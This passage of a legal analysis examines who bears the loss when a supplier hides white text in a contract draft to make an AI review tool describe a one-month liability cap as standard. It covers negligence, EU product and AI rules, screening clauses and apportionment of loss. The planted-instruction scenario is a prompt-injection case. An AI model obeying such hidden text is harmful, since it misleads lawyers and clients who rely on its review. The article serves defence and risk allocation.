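The buyer has no contract with the vendor, so the buyer would have to sue in negligence. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law can already deal with AI harm through contract, negligence and product liability. The statement covers only non-deliberate harm, so it is more relevant to the vendor and the lawyer than to the supplier.

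According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would find difficult to detect. The taskforce's example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. A contract review tool fits the description fairly well, since vendors know about planted text and users can't easily see what a review has left out. The taskforce adds that a developer may be more likely to have taken on this duty if it has issued updates to address known risks. However, a vendor that issued no updates could be careless for that reason.

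A claim against the company that built the underlying model is less likely to succeed. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce does not expect developers of general-purpose models to be generally liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But Out-Law News' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* says the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. On that view, an agent that negotiates and accepts a redline by itself would expose its developer to more risk than a tool that drafts a report for a lawyer to read.

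The buyer would face other obstacles. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, particularly when the parties have no contract. The vendor could also argue that the lawyer ignored its warnings. Microsoft, for example, tells users that its legal agent may miss relevant clauses.

Finally, the vendor could argue that the supplier's deliberate act, rather than any defect in the software, caused the loss. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing often relieves a careless defendant of liability, but not when the defendant's job was to prevent that wrongdoing. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who had agreed to lock up left a house open while he went to buy wallpaper, and he had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took. A vendor that sells screening for hidden text is in a similar position, while one that sells only summaries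 has a better defence.

### What the EU rules add

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only natural persons can claim, so the buyer, which is a company, cannot. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A sole trader who signed the same contract would get nothing either, because losing the benefit of a higher liability cap is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover.

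The EU's AI Act has a more relevant rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems should be resilient to errors and to cyberattacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. White text in a court filing is plausibly such an input.

The rule covers few of the tools that lawyers use, and it does not cover a tool that a law firm uses to review a supply contract. The Act's list of high-risk systems, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes tools that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and tools used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's examples include a system that drafts decisions in small claims. A tool that helps an arbitrator analyse the parties' evidence could also qualify.

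Even the courts' tools don't have to comply yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, and most are still in development.

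Law firms may benefit indirectly. A vendor that sells one product to both courts and law firms will have to make the court version robust, and it may not maintain a weaker version for its other customers.

### Contract terms that would allocate the risk

A vendor is unlikely to guarantee that its model will never follow a planted instruction, because nobody knows how to ensure this. It can more easily promise to carry out particular steps. A useful agreement would require the vendor to

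- compare the text layer of every uploaded file with the visible page;
- show the user any hidden text it finds, and keep that text out of the model's input;
- store the extracted text, warnings and model version for an agreed period;
- tell customers when it changes the model or the extraction software.

The firm can test these promises. If it uploads a dummy contract with white text and gets no warning, the vendor is in breach, whatever the model wrote in its report. Bush and Gray suggest asking vendors how they separate instructions from supplied content, clean inputs and test for planted instructions. The firm should have the answers written into the agreement, because a reply on a sales call is hard to enforce. It should also ask for a higher liability cap for failures to screen. A $1 million cap for that one breach would be worth more than a vague promise of accuracy capped at $30,000.

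The buyer and the supplier can also make promises to each other. Nogacki proposes a clause in which both state whether they use AI to analyse documents, agree to treat each other's documents as untrusted, and promise not to include content addressed to automated systems. The last promise is too broad as written, because it would forbid signature codes and descriptions for screen readers. It also wouldn't cover a slanted description, which isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

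A promise in the supply contract also comes too late, because it takes effect when the parties sign, after the white text has already influenced the review. The parties could put the promise in the confidentiality agreement that they sign before exchanging drafts. They could also have the final contract state as a fact that neither side has placed hidden text in any draft to influence how software describes or assesses it. If the supplier had done so, the buyer would have a false statement on which to base a fraud claim. Finding one is otherwise the buyer's hardest problem, because an instruction to treat a cap as standard is neither true nor false.

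The contract should also say that the liability cap doesn't apply to a breach of this promise. Otherwise the supplier could plant text to protect a one-month cap and then rely on the same cap when the buyer found out.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose an English court hears the buyer's claim and finds that the supplier would have accepted a twelve-month cap, so the loss is $550,000. The law firm forwarded the report without reading clause 18.2. The firm pays the vendor $30,000 a year, and their agreement limits the vendor's liability to that amount.

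If both the supplier and the firm are liable, the buyer can collect the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can claim a contribution from the other. The court divides the loss fairly between them. In *Nationwide v Dunlop Haywards* (2009), a lender lost money because a valuer lied about a property and the lender's solicitors were negligent. The judge put 80 percent of the loss on the valuer's firm and 20 percent on the solicitors. The table applies that split to the supply contract.

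| Facts | Supplier | Law firm | Vendor | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier planted the text, and the vendor never promised to screen | $440,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The supplier planted the text, and the vendor broke a promise to screen | $440,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Nobody can prove who planted the text, and the vendor broke a promise to screen | $0 | $520,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
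| The supplier planted the text but is insolvent, and the vendor never promised to screen | $0 | $550,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The firm warned the buyer about the cap, but the buyer signed anyway | $0 | $0 | $0 | $550,000 |

Some US states instead make each defendant pay only its own share. In those states, the buyer rather than the law firm could bear the $440,000 that an insolvent supplier can't pay.

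The supplier may well be insolvent, since a supplier that stops delivering has often run out of money. The buyer's advisers will probably pursue the law firm first, because it has insurance and its duty is much easier to prove than fraud. The firm would then have to decide whether to spend its own money proving who typed the white text on page 31.
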